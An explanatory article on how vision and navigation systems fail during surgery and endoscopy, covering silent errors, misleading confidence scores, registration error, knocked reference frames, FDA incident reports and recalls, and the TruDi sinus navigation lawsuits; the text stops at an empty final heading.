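# How Computer Vision Fails in AI-Assisted Medical Procedures, and How Failures Are Detected and Prevented

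## How vision systems are used in procedures and how they go wrong

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as what they show, where it lies and how it moves. Most medical computer vision software reads scans after the patient has left the scanner, but some works during a procedure. One program shows a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside the skull. Others colour the bile duct on the operating-room screen, draw a box around a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall that can turn into cancer), or steer the arm that holds the camera. Keyhole and robotic operations suit this software because the surgeon already works from a camera inside the body. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that this video requires no additional sensor.

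The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to the end of June 2026. This total counts new versions of a product separately, and merging them leaves 1,195 devices. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries.

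It is harder to count the devices that guide a procedure, because the list sorts devices by review panel and product code. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page puts the Mazor X, a spine surgery robot, under neurology, and FDA cautions there that the list is not comprehensive. Among the 977 entries from January 2023 onward, Alshahrani found 21 surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems in the neurology panel and 16 polyp detectors in the gastroenterology panel. Together these are just under 4% of the entries, probably an undercount because other panels also include guidance devices. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 FDA listings by function and put 104 of them (7.7%) under treatment planning and therapeutic support. That class can include planning done before the procedure, and it may leave out polyp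 detectors, which interpret images. Neither count isolates guidance devices exactly, but both suggest they are a small minority.

Authorisation also does not mean that a system is widely used. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026), which includes a survey of 53 surgeons on five continents, describes the clinical use of AI during operations as still limited.

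### One frame, from the camera to the hand

During keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon puts a laparoscope, a thin tube with a lens and a light, through a small cut in the abdomen. Its sensor records video at 25 or more frames a second. Each frame has about two million pixels, each recorded as three colour values.

The camera image may already lack information the software needs. Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides it from the camera, as when an instrument or a fold of fat lies between the lens and the duct. Image degradation is a loss of quality across the whole picture, which can result from smoke from a cauterising tool, blood on the lens, blur, glare or video compression. Most models return an answer for every frame they receive, so software further down the chain will usually guess at what the camera did not record. *Artificial Intelligence in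 Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review by Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), describes anatomy-recognition models that match or beat most human raters on certain structures but still have blind spots where tissue intermittently covers the anatomy.

The software then processes the image by shrinking the frame, adjusting its colours and passing it to the model in the required format. Shrinking takes little computation or time, but it removes detail, so a duct 20 pixels wide in the original is only 5 pixels wide once the frame is reduced to a quarter of its original width and height.

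The model is usually a deep neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm changes those numbers until the outputs agree with labels that clinicians have drawn on example images. The trained network links patterns of pixels to labels statistically, but it contains no account of where a duct must run or what it connects. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field from laboratory to clinic, describes vision systems for cancer surgery as preliminary and based on "uncontrolled pixel-level associations", despite their exceptional reported accuracies.

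A link learned from one set of images may not hold for another. Domain shift is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it processes in use. A new brand of endoscope, an inflamed gallbladder or a different surgical technique can cause it. The available surgical datasets create this risk because, as Mascagni and colleagues point out, they come mostly from a few academic centres in high-income countries. Pescio and colleagues report warnings from deployment studies that a model trained at one site may perform worse at another hospital or on another device.

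The output then goes to a screen, typically as a coloured layer over the live video, or to a robot as a command. Delay can make the output wrong even when the model interpreted the frame correctly. If the chain takes 200 milliseconds, or five frames at 25 frames a second, the on-screen outline of an instrument moving at 50 millimetres a second trails the real instrument by 10 millimetres.

Last, the clinician decides whether to act, considering the system's output alongside the plain video, the feel of the tissue and what they know about the patient. The weight given to the output varies, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over one's own observation) can lead clinicians to rely on it too much.

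Navigation systems use a CT or MRI scan made before the operation as a map, and a tracking device measures where the instruments are in the room. Registration aligns the scan with the patient's body, so that a position in one can be shown in the other. Every position on the screen depends on that alignment.

### What a wrong output does

The harm that follows from an error depends heavily on what the output is for.

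A navigation system shows a position, often as crosshairs on a scan. When the position is wrong, the crosshairs still appear on a sharp image of real anatomy, but they mark the wrong part, and a surgeon who follows them may drill or cut in the wrong place. The surgeon can check the system by touching a landmark whose location is certain, such as a bony ridge, and seeing whether the screen shows the same location.

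Software that marks anatomy overlays colour directly on the tissue. In principle, this makes it easy for a surgeon to compare the marking with the tissue underneath, though the colour hides some of that tissue. A surgeon may well notice a patch of liver that the software has coloured as duct, but is less likely to notice a duct it has left uncoloured, because the duct looks like ordinary tissue.

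The asymmetry is sharper with alerts. A clinician can look at the spot flagged by a false alarm and dismiss it, losing a few seconds and some patience. But when a detector misses a polyp, it gives no alert, just as it would over healthy bowel, so only someone who finds the polyp by other means will learn that the software failed.

When a vision system's output controls an instrument, an error moves the instrument before anyone has checked the output. A robotic camera holder that follows the wrong tool gives the surgeon a useless view, which is annoying but usually recoverable. A misdirected needle or blade can injure the patient. Pescio and colleagues report that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy (Level 0), so the surgeon commands every movement. They regard camera control as a natural place for autonomy to begin because it doesn't interfere with surgical judgement.

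A 2026 FDA discussion paper sorts risk in a similar way. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the agency considers two scales, the consequences of an incorrect output and the activity the software performs, including how independently it performs it. The paper covers only devices built on generative AI and is not guidance, but the scales fit the systems described here. For example, a camera holder works fairly independently but its mistakes are mostly mild, while a navigation display moves nothing but can blind a patient if it shows a wrong position near the optic nerve.

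### Why a procedure forgives less than a scan

A radiologist who doubts a marking on a scan can zoom in, pull up earlier images or ask a colleague, and the scan doesn't change in the meantime. A surgeon has seconds, sometimes less, to interpret tissue that moves as the patient breathes, bleeds and changes shape when pulled. Mascagni and colleagues compare surgery with aviation, where instruments and flight recorders give continuous awareness of the situation, but they acknowledge that deformable anatomy that differs from patient to patient is fundamentally less measurable than the state of an aircraft.

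Some steps also cannot be undone. If a surgeon mistakes the common bile duct, which drains the liver, for the small duct of the gallbladder and cuts it, a correct label two seconds later comes too late to prevent the injury.

These conditions limit the technology as well as making its errors more harmful. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, a scoping review, found that AI is still more limited during operations than before them. It lists latency and the need for fast, interpretable output among the barriers. Most of the evidence it found was retrospective or proof-of-concept work, with few prospective validations. Much of what is known about these systems is therefore their accuracy on recorded video, which does not show how a surgeon would react to the output.

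### Failures that nobody sees

Everyone in the room notices a visible failure, such as a frozen screen, an error message or crosshairs that vanish. The advantage of such a failure is that the surgeon stops relying on the system and continues by eye.

A silent failure is a wrong output shown with no warning and no visible loss of confidence. For example, the coloured outline of the gallbladder's duct might slide 5 millimetres onto a neighbouring structure while its edge stays crisp, its colour stays steady, and its label still reads "cystic duct". A program will find no fault if it checks only that the camera delivered a frame and that the model received an input of the right size and returned an output of the right form within the time allowed.

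Mascagni and colleagues cite work in which several vision models ran at once on certified hardware, analysing live keyhole surgery with "no malfunctions across early-stage clinical evaluations". This is good evidence that the equipment keeps running in a real operating room, which was not guaranteed. It is weaker evidence that the outputs were right, because a count of malfunctions may not include a wrong outline that nobody noticed.

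Catching a silent failure requires a second source of information, such as a bony landmark, another sensor, or the surgeon's own view of the tissue. A run-time monitor can also provide it. This is a separate program that estimates, during use, whether the model's current output is trustworthy.

### Measuring an outline: masks and overlap

Many of these systems rely on segmentation, which labels each pixel of an image by what it shows. The pixels that the model assigns to an object form that object's mask. Researchers score a mask by comparing it with one drawn by an expert, usually using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two masks overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

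Suppose an instrument covers 10,000 pixels. The model predicts a mask of 8,000 pixels, and 6,000 of those lie on the instrument. The combined area, with the overlap counted once, is 10,000 + 8,000 − 6,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5. A perfect match would give 1, and two masks that do not overlap would give 0.

In this example, an IoU of 0.5 means that the model missed 4,000 pixels of the instrument and wrongly marked 2,000 other pixels as instrument. IoU doesn't show where those pixels are. If the missing pixels lie along the shaft, the error matters little to the surgeon, but if they include the tip, which is the part that cuts, the mask is close to useless.

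A model can fail completely for a short time and still have a high average score. If it scores 0.9 on 950 frames of a 1,000-frame video (40 seconds at 25 frames per second) and 0 on the other 50, its mean score is 0.855, even though it was completely wrong for two seconds.

There is a more basic problem. IoU needs the true mask, and during an operation nobody has one.

### Why a confidence score can stay high

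The software attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output. A segmentation model does this for every pixel. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns these into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a pixel gets raw scores of 5 for "cystic duct", 1 for "common bile duct" and 0 for "background". Raising e to each score gives about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "cystic duct" is 148.4 / 152.1, or roughly 0.98. Lowering all three scores by 10, to −5, −9 and −10, leaves the confidence at 0.98, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A pixel that fits every label badly can therefore get as high a confidence as one that fits a label well, as long as it fits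 one label less badly than the rest. And because the confidences must add up to 1, softmax divides them among the available labels even when the pixel shows smoke and "smoke" is not a label.

The score can still be useful. Developers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 900 of every 1,000 pixels scored at 0.9 are right. But they can check this only on labelled images, and the result holds for images like those. Ordinary training raises the score for correct labels in the training set but does nothing in particular to keep it low on kinds of images the set didn't contain. Domain shift can therefore make the answer wrong while the confidence stays high. Look-alike anatomy is a problem even without domain shift, since a wrong duct with the same colour and texture as the right one will produce similar scores. Other uncertainty scores, such as entropy,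 which measures how widely the shares are spread across the labels, have much of the same weakness if they are computed from the same shares.

### Three slow errors called drift

Engineers and hospital staff use the word "drift" for three different problems, which run on very different clocks and need different remedies.

A program that follows a point through video estimates the point's movement from each frame to the next and adds the estimates together, so small errors accumulate. This is called tracking drift. At 25 frames per second, an error of a tenth of a pixel per frame, always in the same direction, grows to 2.5 pixels after one second and 50 pixels after twenty, even though no single step looks wrong. Finding the point again in the current image, without using the earlier frames, removes the accumulated error.

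Performance drift is a decline in a system's accuracy over weeks or years as equipment, patients or practice change. Gradual domain shift is a common cause. If a polyp detector caught 95 of every 100 polyps in January and catches 88 in December, no single colonoscopy will reveal the decline. Someone has to track results across many patients to notice it, and restarting the machine does not fix it.

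Alignment loss occurs when a registration that was correct at the start of a procedure becomes wrong during it, because a reference marker was knocked or the body changed shape. The best-known example is brain shift, in which the brain moves and deforms during surgery while the scan on the screen stays the same. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* describes systems that add ultrasound or optical imaging during surgery to keep the map accurate despite the deformation. Without this kind of correction, the crosshairs will be off by however far the brain has moved, even if the tracking device locates the instrument in the room to within a fraction of a millimetre.

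## Surgical navigation that loses its alignment

Surgeons rely on navigation systems most when they can't see the target, such as a deep brain tumour or the inside of a vertebra where they are about to place a screw. Some systems locate the instrument with a magnetic field, which doesn't need a clear view, but metal in the room can interfere with it. Optical tracking, which uses cameras, is the dominant technology in image-guided brain surgery, according to *LARK* (Sideris, Cree and colleagues, 2026), a paper that describes a low-cost tracker. Optical tracking is an older kind of computer vision, in which the software measures the positions of a few markers and does not try to recognise anatomy.

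### From the cameras to the crosshairs

A standard tracking unit has two infrared cameras a known distance apart. Reflective spheres on the instrument appear as bright dots in each camera's image. A dot in one image gives only the sphere's direction, because the sphere could be anywhere along the line from the camera through that dot. The software finds the sphere's position by triangulation, calculating where this line meets the corresponding line from the second camera. With three or more spheres in a known rigid pattern, it can calculate the instrument's orientation as well as its position. It then uses the instrument's stored dimensions to locate the tip.

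More spheres sit on a reference frame that staff fix to the patient. In brain surgery, the frame is usually attached to the clamp that holds the skull. The software calculates the instrument's position relative to this frame, so moving the cameras during the operation doesn't spoil the map. However, this means the software uses the frame's position as a stand-in for the patient's.

Registration then links the frame to the scan. Medtronic's *Synergy Cranial Optical Pocket Guide* (2010), a manual for one such system, describes two methods. In the first, the surgeon touches the tip of the nose, the centre of the forehead and a point three centimetres to one side of it, then slides a pointer over the firm, bony parts of the face and scalp. The software records a trail of points and matches it to a 3D model built from the scan. In the second, the surgeon marks at least four landmarks on the scan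 and touches the same ones on the patient. After either method, the surgeon touches at least three identifiable points to check whether the crosshairs land on them.

From then on, the software finds the tip on the scan by chaining these measurements together:

p(scan) = R × F⁻¹ × T × p(tip)

Here p(tip) is the position of the tip relative to the spheres on the instrument. T is the instrument's position and orientation as measured by the cameras, and F is the same measurement for the reference frame. The inverse of F converts camera coordinates to frame coordinates, and R, the registration, converts those to a position on the scan. The cameras update T and F many times a second, but R stays as it was at the start of the operation unless somebody repeats the registration.

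### Why a close fit can hide a large error

Even careful registration leaves a small error. This error is easiest to analyse when the surgeon registers with fiducials, markers that are visible on the scan and that the surgeon can also touch on the patient.

Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the error in finding each marker. Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance left between matching markers after the software has aligned the two sets as closely as possible. Target registration error (TRE) is the distance between the true position of some other point, such as the tumour, and the position the registration gives it. The surgeon cares about TRE, but the software can calculate only FRE, because it has measured positions only for the points the surgeon has touched.

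MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a set of university course notes, gives an approximation for the expected TRE that Fitzpatrick and colleagues published in 1998:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × (1 + ⅓ Σ dₖ² / fₖ²)

The squared errors are averages over many registrations, and N is the number of markers. The sum runs over the three principal axes of the marker arrangement (k = 1, 2 and 3), which are perpendicular lines through the markers' centre, set by the directions in which the markers spread out. The ratio dₖ/fₖ compares the target's distance from axis k, dₖ, with the markers' root-mean-square distance from the same axis, fₖ.

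With six markers and an FLE of 1 mm, every dₖ is zero at the markers' centre, so TRE² is 1/6 and TRE is 0.41 mm. For a target where d/f is 2 on each axis, each term in the sum is 4, the sum is 12, and a third of that is 4, so TRE² = (1/6) × (1 + 4) = 0.83 and TRE is 0.91 mm. The error more than doubles even though the surgeon located the markers equally well. Navigation using markers on the forehead and nose is therefore more accurate near the face than at the back of the head.

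The course notes also give the expected FRE as FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE². With six markers and an FLE of 1 mm, the FRE is 0.82 mm wherever the target is. Using only four markers lowers the FRE to 0.71 mm, which makes the fit look better, but the guidance is less accurate because the TRE at the markers' centre rises from 0.41 to 0.50 mm.

Those figures are averages, but even on a particular patient, an unusually close fit does not mean an unusually accurate registration. In *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, Fitzpatrick (2009) proved to a first approximation that, for a given system with normally distributed localisation error, every measure of how well the markers fit is statistically independent of TRE. Computer simulations of the exact problem also showed no correlation. He concluded that surgeons should stop using such measures to judge the registration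 of an individual patient.

This advice conflicts somewhat with practice. Medtronic's guide describes software that displays a predicted error and blocks navigation if it is above 5.0 mm. Such a limit probably still has some use, because Fitzpatrick's proof assumes ordinary random error. Touching the wrong landmark is a different kind of mistake, and may well produce a very poor fit. A high error value is therefore a reason to start again, but surgeons can't take a low one as proof that the crosshairs are accurate at the tumour.

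### Blocked views and damaged markers

When someone leans between the cameras and the patient, the system loses track of the spheres and detects the loss. According to Sideris and colleagues, the navigation display usually freezes and guidance stops until the view clears. On the Medtronic system, the crosshairs turn from green to red. The interruption is irritating and lengthens operations, but the failure is visible as long as the surgeon notices the colour.

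Sideris and colleagues judged a partly blocked camera view to be worse than a completely blocked one. They mounted five ordinary colour cameras in a ring on a mock surgical light and tracked a pointer that carried a twelve-sided block with a printed square marker on nearly every face. On a 3D-printed head, the pointer sometimes hid part of the reference block from one camera, which then saw only a single marker at a steep slant. The four corners of one flat square are enough to calculate a position, but the result can be ambiguous and very sensitive to noise.

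In the simplest version of the software, which averaged the cameras' separate estimates, the median error along a traced groove was 1.57 mm with two cameras and 2.82 mm with all five, probably because the bad camera was always among the five but only sometimes among the two. Adding an adaptive Kalman filter, which gives less weight to measurements it estimates to be noisy, cut the five-camera error to 1.49 mm. Some large errors remained because the bad estimate could be both wrong and steady, and the filter had little basis for discounting a steady estimate. Triangulating the marker corners across all the cameras before calculating the pointer's position worked better, with an error of 1.12 mm. A commercial infrared tracker had an error of 0.75 mm on the same grooves.

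Dirt creates a similar problem on a standard system. If blood covers one side of a sphere, the cameras record a lopsided dot and the system slightly misplaces the sphere's centre. The software can test for this by checking the distances between the spheres, which should never change on a rigid instrument. The Medtronic guide tells staff to try another instrument if this geometry error exceeds 0.5 mm. Smaller errors pass the test, and their effect grows towards the tip. If one of two spheres 50 mm apart appears 0.3 mm out of place, the instrument can seem tilted by about a third of a degree, and a tip 200 mm away then appears 1.2 mm from its true position.

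Comparing the distances between the spheres can't reveal a bent tip, because bending the tip doesn't move the spheres. To check for a bent tip, the guide has the user place it in a small pit at a known position on the reference frame. If the screen shows the tip more than 2.0 mm from the pit, the guide again advises using another instrument. If the instrument bends after passing this test, the user gets no warning.

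### When the frame or the tissue moves

If an assistant's elbow knocks the reference frame, the cameras still detect all of its spheres in the correct pattern. The software therefore treats the frame's movement as movement of the whole patient and shifts the map to match. The crosshairs stay green and follow the instrument smoothly, but they are in the wrong place from then on.

The error depends on the target's distance from the frame as well as on how far the knock moves the frame. If the frame turns by a small angle, a point shifts on the map by roughly that angle in radians times the point's distance from the frame. Half a degree is 0.0087 radians, so a target 150 mm away shifts by 1.3 mm, and one 300 mm away by 2.6 mm. Any sideways slip of the frame adds to this. This is why Medtronic advises placing the frame as close to the operating field as possible, and why its software shows a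 message during registration if a landmark is more than 30 cm from the frame.

The frame's position can also change when staff swap a non-sterile frame for a sterile one. In the routine that the guide describes, staff register the patient with the non-sterile frame, remove it, cover the patient with a drape, and screw the sterile frame to the same mount through the plastic. A post and a notch keep the sterile frame in the original orientation. If it does not sit exactly where the first frame did, the navigation loses its alignment, just as it would if someone had knocked the frame.

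Brain shift can occur without the frame moving. The cameras cannot detect it, because they track the frame and the instrument, and neither is attached to the brain. Similarly, in spinal surgery, a frame attached to one vertebra no longer reliably indicates the position of another when the spine bends between them.

### What the incident reports contain

In June 2017, FDA issued a safety communication to surgeons, *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems*, about these problems in systems that need no rigid frame around the patient's head, which are the more common type. According to the agency, accuracy errors had led to deaths, serious or life-threatening injuries, and inaccurate, prolonged or abandoned procedures. It traced the errors to software and hardware faults, mistakes in setup and use, incompatible instruments, shifting anatomy, poor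 registration or a moved reference, and inadequate scans. It also warned that a system "cannot immediately detect" movement of the reference relative to the patient.

The communication is good evidence that misalignment has harmed patients, but it doesn't include the number of deaths or injuries, how often each cause was responsible, or any data from which to calculate a rate. FDA found no system riskier than the others and still considered the benefits greater than the risks.

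Counts do exist for one product. The NavLock Tracker is a Medtronic accessory that carries the reflective markers for instruments used in spinal fusion and similar operations. Mezher (2017), in *FDA, Medtronic Warn on Surgical Navigation Device*, reported that FDA had identified 196 adverse event reports linked to it between January 2013 and March 2017:

| Type of event | All reports | Mention another company's instrument | Do not mention one |
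|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Serious injury | 34 | 11 | 23 |
| Malfunction | 160 | 15 | 145 |
| Total | 196 | 28 | 168 |

Of the 28 reports that mention another company's instrument, 13 (46%) involve a death or serious injury, compared with 23 of the other 168 (14%). The difference may arise because the software could assume the wrong length or shape for the instrument attached to the tracker. The screen would then show the tip in the wrong place even if the tracker's own position was correct. According to Orthopedics This Week, most of the reported injuries were spinal injuries from misaligned or misplaced screws, regardless of which company made the instrument.

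Still, the table is inconclusive. ORTHOWORLD relays FDA's caution that the reports contain too little information to show whether, or how much, the other companies' instruments contributed. Hospitals may also be more likely to mention an unusual instrument when a patient has died than when a screen has malfunctioned. And nobody knows how many operations used the tracker without incident. The reports about the TruDi sinus navigation system have the same gap.

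Medtronic and FDA also disagreed about which instruments surgeons should use with NavLock. FDA had cleared instruments from several other manufacturers for use with it, and both deaths followed operations with instruments that lacked this clearance. Medtronic, which sells competing instruments, told surgeons to use only its own. Health Canada's *Navlock Tracker* (2017), a recall notice, states that the trackers were performing as designed and that Medtronic had validated no other company's instruments for them. This is compatible with FDA's narrower advice, since FDA can clear an instrument that Medtronic hasn't validated.

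Software can also display the wrong position when the tracking is accurate. In November 2021, Medtronic sent hospitals a correction for a program that guides brain biopsies. According to FDA's recall record, the on-screen depth gauge could fall out of sync with the rest of the display and might then show the needle in the wrong position. A surgeon had some chance of noticing, because the gauge would not match the rest of the display.

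ARVIS Shoulder, an augmented-reality navigation system for shoulder replacement, was recalled in September 2025 because of an issue with its AI planning software, which is used before navigation begins. The planning software builds a bone model from a CT scan, and the surgeon uses the model to choose where the implant should go. During the operation, the navigation software matches the model to landmarks on the patient and guides the surgeon to the plan. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ARVIS* (2025), the issue was identified through a complaint and could leave the implant misaligned or reduce the shoulder's range of movement. FDA attributed it to "software change control", meaning how the manufacturer managed changes to its program.

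The recall covered 21 systems in 15 states. The manufacturer, Kico Knee Innovation Company, withdrew the affected plans, returned the software to the specification that FDA had most recently cleared, and said it would ask surgeons to replan upcoming cases. The record describes possible harm but mentions no injured patient. It gives no sign of a fault in tracking or registration, so the case shows that accurate alignment is not enough. If the plan is wrong, a perfectly aligned system will guide the surgeon to the wrong place, and touching a landmark will not reveal the error.

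### Drawing the scan over live video

An augmented-reality overlay draws the anatomy from the scan onto the live picture, instead of marking a position on the scan. A current example is TESSA, a system from the device maker Smith+Nephew for reconstructing the anterior cruciate ligament of the knee. The surgeon replaces the torn ligament with a graft that runs through a tunnel drilled in the thigh bone, and a badly placed tunnel can cause the graft to fail. According to Smith+Nephew (2026), TESSA uses deep learning to build a 3D bone model from the patient's scan, then overlays the model on video from the arthroscope, the thin camera inside the joint. The company planned to launch TESSA in the third quarter of 2026.

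Overlay software of this kind needs a registration to draw the bone in the right place, as any navigation system does. It also needs data on the arthroscope's lens distortion and its position relative to the bone. Errors in any of these add to the error on the screen, as does any delay between capturing the image and displaying it.

Sideways errors in the overlay are much easier to see than depth errors. If the drawn bone sits 2 mm to one side, its edge no longer follows the real edge, and a surgeon can spot the mismatch wherever the real edge is in view. A bone drawn 2 mm too near the camera only looks slightly too big, by about 7% if the bone surface is 30 mm from the lens. This is easy to miss, particularly when tissue hides most of the outline. Moving the arthroscope to look from another angle turns part of the depth error into a sideways one, which is easier to see.

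FDA authorised TESSA in July 2026 as the first device of a new type. The order from FDA (2026) requires makers of such devices to measure the accuracy of the system and of the whole procedure in a realistic model, such as a cadaver or an animal, and to check there that the markers inside the joint remain intact. They must also test image quality and delay, and state on the labelling the device's accuracy and precision and the conditions that could reduce them. The order contains no accuracy figure. Smith+Nephew promises greater accuracy in its announcement, citing an internal report and a comparison with published results for standard techniques. This is weaker evidence than a trial that compares TESSA directly with those techniques.

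Sideris and colleagues cite a study by Hein and colleagues (2025) that used learned models and several cameras to track unmarked instruments during spine surgery on cadaver specimens. With five fixed cameras and conditions like those in training, the position error was 1.01 mm for one instrument and 2.79 mm for another. Accuracy also fell in an operating room that was not in the training data, which is an example of domain shift. These figures give some sense of scale, but they measure only the error in locating an instrument. An overlay on a surgeon's screen would add errors from registration and the lens model.

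### Checks during the operation

The main safeguard is still to touch a known landmark and check where the screen shows it. The FDA recommends doing this repeatedly throughout the operation, and advises surgeons not to rely on a system that still looks inaccurate after troubleshooting. A bent tip, a dirty sphere, a knocked frame and a poor registration all put the crosshairs in the wrong place, so this one check can reveal any of them, even if the surgeon doesn't know which is the cause.

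Checking against a landmark can still miss errors. The error at the target may be larger than the error at the landmark because the target lies further from the frame or the markers. Judging a millimetre by eye on a screen is also hard. Landmarks on bone don't reveal brain shift, so after the brain has sagged, a landmark on the skull will still match the scan perfectly even though the tumour has moved. When an error is suspected, FDA advises confirming the instrument's position with a new image taken during the operation, or continuing without navigation.

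Medtronic's guide describes a way to quantify the check. Early in the operation, the surgeon creates four fixed points on the exposed anatomy and records them with the pointer. Whenever the pointer later returns to one of them, the screen shows its distance from the recorded position. A distance of more than 2 mm suggests that the frame has moved relative to the patient. The surgeon should then test several landmarks and, if the error persists, can register the patient again from the four points. Without these points, a surgeon whose frame has moved must repeat the full registration or give up navigation, and by then the drape may cover the face, which was used for the first registration. The 2 mm threshold is fairly loose, since the half-degree turn from the earlier example, which displaces a point 150 mm away by 1.3 mm, would not reach it.

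Redundant cameras protect against a blocked view. On the printed head, Sideris and colleagues measured a median target error of 2.73 mm with one camera and 1.28 mm with five cameras plus triangulation and filtering. The commercial infrared tracker reached 1.09 mm. Their tracking hardware cost under $1,000, compared with $8,000 to $25,000 for the tracking module of a commercial system, but it is a research device tested only on models. Extra cameras don't help if the frame is knocked, because they would all see it in the same wrong place. A second frame on the same bone could reveal the movement, since the distance between the two should never change.

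Automatic registration uses a scanner in the operating room, so nobody has to touch landmarks. This removes some human error, but the registration can still fail. In 2019 Medtronic corrected its software for placing deep brain stimulation electrodes after problems with automatic registration in certain combinations of equipment. AuntMinnie's *Medtronic recalls StealthStation DBS software* reports that the FDA had received 33 adverse event reports, 11 of them about injuries. Medtronic's instructions to hospitals included manually checking accuracy on several known landmarks before navigating, to catch errors in the automatic registration.

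### Tests on the bench

Before a system reaches patients, engineers can measure its target error on a phantom, an object with points at precisely known positions. Sideris and colleagues used a machined metal grid with 25 such points. They registered the grid with nine points, measured the error at the other sixteen, and repeated the process 20 times. The two groups must be separate because the error at the registration points is FRE, not target error.

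Results from a phantom can carry over to patients better than one might expect. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* explains that when markers are implanted in bone, registration error depends on how well the system locates the markers and hardly at all on the object they are attached to. This reasoning doesn't apply to soft tissue or account for what happens to the equipment in a busy operating room.

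The choice of test points also affects the measured error. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a 2026 paper on spinal navigation, measured target error at three points on the registration frame itself. This excludes pointer-handling errors from the comparison, but by the approximation above, targets so close to the markers should give smaller errors than a vertebra farther away.

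ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes two relevant bench tests. F2554 measures the positional accuracy of a computer-assisted surgery system under laboratory conditions. F3107 tests the reference frame. Engineers measure accuracy, disturb the frame mechanically, as surgical tools would, and measure again. A frame that comes loose under a saw or drill should fail this test, even if it could pass a laboratory accuracy test.

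## The TruDi sinus navigation reports

TruDi is a navigation system that ear, nose and throat surgeons use in the sinuses and at the base of the skull. According to Hearing Review, surgeons completed the first operations with it on 16 April 2018. In September 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that sold TruDi, added software built with machine learning. Reuters investigated what happened after that change and published its findings in February 2026. The full text is in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

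Before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. The reports are unconfirmed. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. One describes the fluid that surrounds the brain leaking from a patient's nose, and another describes a surgeon puncturing the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

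The AI could have made the device dangerous, but based on the published design, the learned software is unlikely to have directly caused a wrong instrument position. The counts alone are also not enough to establish that the risk to each patient rose.

### The two lawsuits

Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. Each had a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a blocked sinus. Marc Dean performed both operations. The AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph* and *Donna Fernihough* pages date Ralph's to 23 June 2022 and Fernihough's to 19 May 2023.

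Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, and that damage to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain, led to a clot and a stroke. Her lawyer said in court that, according to the surgeon's records, the surgeon had "no idea" he was close to the artery. Reuters could not check this because a court order restricts access to the records.

Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day. According to her suit, Acclarent's president at the time wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and Acclarent lowered its safety standards to get to market sooner. She also claims that the company set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and the former president did not respond to its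 request for comment. Dean's lawyer said Dean could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees from 2014 through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. FDA's January 2020 clearance summary for version 2 of the system, reproduced by Innolitics, partly supports this. It lists Biosense Webster (Israel) as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. But the summary predates the learned software, so it can't show who designed that software.

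Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. That fairly describes what such reports can establish. Integra also said there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries. Outsiders can't really test that statement or the plaintiffs' claims while the supporting material stays under court protection.

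An appeals court ruling in June 2024 concerned procedure, not whether the device was at fault. Before suing, Ralph had asked a Texas court to order Acclarent to testify and produce documents. According to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*, she wanted to know who supplied the AI component and why Acclarent had included it. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court directed it to vacate the order in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). Yeary (2024), whose commentary sides with the company, notes that Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the supplier and giving the component's FDA status. Ralph would accept that information only from a deposition. She had already obtained evidence from her surgeon and from the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, but her side called it "inconclusive" about the cause of her injury.

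Both lawsuits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation. TruDi remains on the market. In October 2026, Integra LifeSciences (2026) listed the system among the products it would show at a meeting of ear, nose and throat surgeons.

### A magnetic field, not a camera

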